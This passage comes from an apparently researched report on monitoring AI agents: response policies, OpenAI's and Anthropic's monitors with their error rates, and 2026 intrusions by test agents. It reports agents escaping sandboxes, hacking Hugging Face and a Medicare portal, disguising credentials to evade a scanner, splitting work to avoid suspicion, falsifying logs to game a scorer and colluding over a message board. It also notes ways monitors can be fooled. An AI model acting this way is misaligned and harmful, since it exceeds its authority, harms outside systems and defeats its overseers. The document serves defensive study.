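The bound also assumes that the set of theories is countable and includes the true theory from the beginning, with a probability above zero. The monitor must calculate the probabilities correctly, but a real one would estimate them with a neural network, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. Someone also has to define harm and supply data about it.

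An agent might tamper with the record of harm instead of avoiding harm. While the record is accurate, the data can't distinguish the theory that predicts actual harm from the theory that predicts recorded harm. A small enough α would probably keep both theories in the set until the record first fails. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harm, the monitor can then try to block the first attempt.

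### Choosing a response

The monitor can respond to an alarm in four main ways: log the action for later review, warn the agent, block the action and ask for another, or pause the agent until a person has checked what happened.

| Response | Delay | Cost of a false alarm | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | None | Almost nothing | Nothing in this session, but it may help to catch later ones |
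| Warn the agent | Usually seconds | Some extra computation, perhaps a needlessly cautious agent | Mistakes that the agent is willing to correct |
| Block and ask for a new action | Seconds to minutes | Lost work, sometimes the whole task | The blocked action, unless the agent finds another route |
| Pause for a person | Minutes to hours | The person's time and a stalled task | Anything the agent has not yet set in motion |

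Warning works best on agents that have made a mistake. If an agent is deliberately trying to empty the database, a warning reveals that a monitor is watching and which action it noticed. Blocking doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but Zhao and colleagues' tests showed that a gate can raise safety scores just by stopping work. A blocked agent can also try again. If a monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions, and the misses are independent, an agent that tries five different ones has a 67% chance of getting at least one through. The operator should therefore limit the number of attempts.

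Pausing the agent is the most reliable response, but it has to happen in time. Pausing the maintenance agent after step 8 would not stop the wipe. A pause can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. If one flagged session in 2,270 is real and each pause takes $10 of someone's time, stopping one real case costs about $22,700, which is probably less than the firm's records are worth. But a person who has dismissed two thousand false alarms may dismiss the real one too, so a second-stage review should come before any pause.

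A reasonable rule is to choose among the responses based on whether anyone can undo the predicted effects and how much usable lead time remains.

1. If someone can easily undo the effects, let the action run and log it. Add a warning if the agent seems to have made a mistake.
2. If nobody can undo the effects but they depend on a later action, compare the usable lead time with the time a person needs to respond. If there is enough time, alert a person and let the agent continue. If not, block the action and ask for another.
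3. If the proposed action is the last one at which stopping the agent would help, hold it and pause for a person, even on moderate suspicion.
4. If the agent heads for the same state again after a block, pause it.

When the maintenance agent queues the wipe at step 6, the operator can still cancel it, because nothing is lost until the wipe is confirmed at step 8. At five seconds per step, that leaves about ten seconds, and a person might need ten minutes. The monitor should therefore block the command and ask the agent for another. If the agent queues the wipe again, the monitor should pause the agent. If the monitor misses both attempts, it can still hold the confirmation. For this to work, someone has to mark the irreversible commands in advance, and the monitor has to check them every time, even if the session has looked ordinary until then.

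## What monitors of agents in real use have caught and missed

OpenAI and Anthropic both run monitors on agents that do real work and have published some results. The monitors have caught agents getting around restrictions and stopped a few destructive commands before they ran. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents twice got into outside systems during internal tests, and no action monitor caught either intrusion while it was happening.

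### Reviewing sessions after they end

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads everything in a session, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of the end, assigns a category and a severity, and sends suspicious cases to people. Because the review happens afterward, the monitor can't stop anything during the session. OpenAI says a shorter delay would make the monitor more useful and could eventually allow checks before actions run.

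Over five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. In one case it describes, an agent denied access tried several ways around the restriction and split its work into small steps so that none looked suspicious. It eventually switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, which made similar incidents rarer but didn't end them.

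The number of alerts depends on how often agents misbehave and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor notices, and these figures don't show how much each contributes. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary use. The monitor may have raised no top-level alerts because no agent schemed, or because it can't recognise an agent that schemes carefully.

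The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is a partial check on how much it misses. If those reports were a random sample of all incidents, catching 30 out of 30 would make a miss rate above about 10% unlikely. But Tarre doesn't give the number of reports, and they are unlikely to be a random sample, because employees report what they happen to see. An agent that hid its aim well could escape both the employee and the monitor. OpenAI also says the monitor performed perfectly in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, but that the test is easier than real use in several ways.

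Less than 0.1% of the traffic is outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local set-ups. That could still be as many as 10,000 of every ten million trajectories, ten times the number of moderate alerts in the whole period.

### Steps that looked acceptable one at a time

Reading whole sessions matters more as agents work for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving employees limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. When this model ran into a restriction, it often kept trying, while earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user.

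In one internal test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model, which was the aim of a public competition. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the competition's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub. Other competitors had seen and used the method before OpenAI withdrew it.

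In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. But the model also wrote, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner, so a reviewer that read those words could easily have caught it. The case shows that checks on single actions can fail, but it doesn't show that a trajectory monitor would catch an agent that doesn't disclose what it is doing.

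OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it, the company turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory during the session. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

OpenAI evaluated the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before and that every action they missed was of low severity. It gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or number of cases. The replay isn't an exact comparison because the model doesn't behave the same way each time. The situations also came from the same deployment that had prompted the redesign, so the result is weak evidence of how well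 the safeguards would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

The low-severity label is also debatable. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. The monitor could not have predicted the timeout, so this was a serious miss even though the outcome was minor.

OpenAI says it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began restoring access. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been tuning them to interrupt less. Without published error rates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much this tuning reduces detection.

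### Checking commands before they run

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a classifier makes that decision instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the user's project and actions that only read files go ahead without review, while most other actions go to the classifier.

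The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Unlike OpenAI's monitor, it doesn't read what the agent writes about its own actions, because Anthropic doesn't want the agent to talk the classifier into a bad decision. It doesn't read the results of commands either, since these may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic gave it both, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

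A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

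The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history. A better forecast of the consequences wouldn't help in these cases, because the classifier had already identified what the command would do.

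Even with a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, 55% of harmless sessions with 200 reviewed actions would have at least one false block if errors were independent. Auto mode makes this tolerable by giving the agent the reason for the block and letting the agent look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and asks a person.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with human approval. Users approve 97% of the requests they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's research vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The gap between human approval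 and auto mode is probably smaller for people working on their own projects, because the testers weren't and had little to lose. The decline over a session is still a good reason to save human review for a small number of alarms.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then reduced the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7% by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of those it had previously missed.

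The clearest successes are three actions that the classifier blocked inside Anthropic. One agent tried to publish a report on a public site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Another tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. A third was asked to set up read-only access to billing but tried to grant full administrative control.

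Claude Code's auto mode did much worse in an outside test. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the testers used 128 scenarios based on four maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. They varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority, or 81%, and blocked 19.8% of the others. The detailed rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode exempts some kinds of action. Of the 91 that did reach it, the classifier missed 64, or 70%.

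The testers designed many of the requests to leave the agent's authority unclear, so these figures don't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. A language model also did much of the labelling, with people checking it. But the test targets the weakness Anthropic identified, and it suggests the 17% would be much higher for users who give vague instructions.

None of these rates measures how well auto mode detects an agent deliberately steering toward its own goal. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, and says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice.

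### Two intrusions and how long they went unnoticed

On 20 July 2026, the day it published its account of the long-running model, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to be isolated from each other and the internet, but they used a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

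OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, lists several earlier signs. In late May, a team at the company noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity overloaded the shared service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

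Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, after containing it, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked its own agents to the breach only after its security tool raised another alert, on 19 July, about agents attacking OpenAI's research servers. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

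The second intrusion happened earlier but took longer to become known. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, the agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines during an internal test. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

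OpenAI discovered the access in August while reviewing past activity for misaligned behaviour, and notified the Australian government on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected it, and that an investigation will examine why. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that emails and texts show delays in Canberra as well.

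The table includes the attack on OpenAI's own servers because it is the only one of the three in which an alert led to a response the same day.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | OpenAI's research servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of activity | 18 June | 11–13 July | 19 July |
| Was an action monitor running? | Not established | Apparently not on these tests | Apparently not on these tests |
| What raised an alarm? | Nothing known at the time | Security alerts on 27 June and 5 July, about earlier activity | A security alert on 19 July |
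| Who noticed first? | OpenAI, in a later review | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Delay before OpenAI knew | Between 44 and 74 days | Nine days from the first entry | Hours |

The entries about action monitors are partly inferred. OpenAI says its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research work such as tests and training. The ExploitGym runs also lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, because the aim was to measure what the models could do. The Medicare access also happened in an internal test, so the same gap in monitoring may well have applied there.

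### Whether an action monitor would have helped

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI also ran the reviewer that checks some commands in its coding product on a sample of the recorded sessions. In preliminary tests, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session.

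The first claim is plausible because the agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Many agents wanted to falsify the record of their commands to fool the test's automatic scorer, but they showed no interest in altering their written reasoning. A monitor that read this reasoning would therefore have had plenty of evidence.

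However, OpenAI developed the current monitor after it knew what had happened, and it doesn't say how many harmless runs the monitor would also have flagged. Another problem is that staff received a correct alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and traced it to the right test but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

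The events of 19 July show why the time limit matters. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, almost four hours before the agents gained full control of a server, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents also read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

Falsified records could also weaken a monitor that relies on transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified command results in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case they saw was a small test and the steps needed to set up the falsification remained visible. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two statements may refer to different runs or different logs, but either way an operator should record commands somewhere the agent can't reach.

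The incident also suggests that an agent that has been failing at a task for a long time deserves closer monitoring, even if its latest command looks ordinary. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join in.

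### Steering, persistence or a faulty test

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both descriptions fit the agents' final goal but don't settle whether the agents steered deliberately. Under the definition by Ward and colleagues, an agent also intends the means to its goal. The agents broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find useful information there. They would have had no reason to break in if they already had that information.

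Accounts differ on the agents' goal. The Decoder says it was to steal test solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think most of the motivation was to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could trick it. On either account, the intrusion was a means to an end. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others, a sacrifice that wouldn't make sense if the intrusion were a side effect.

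The Hugging Face case is therefore best classified as deliberate steering, driven by persistence and made more likely by a faulty test. The agents had no evident interest in Hugging Face apart from passing the test. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its usual product instructions and software made attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100 times rarer, which would be surprising if the agents had a fixed aim of breaking into systems. But persistence alone was enough for agents to get around a partial repair. OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online on 6 July with the known routes closed, and agents found another way to the internet within two days.

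The Medicare case looks more like ordinary task persistence, though there is much less evidence. An agent looking for statistics went further than OpenAI intended. The public statements don't establish whether it recognised that the files were restricted. If it did, entering the portal was also a deliberate means to an end. If it didn't, the agent misunderstood what it was allowed to read, and a monitor looking for suspicious reasoning might have found nothing to flag.
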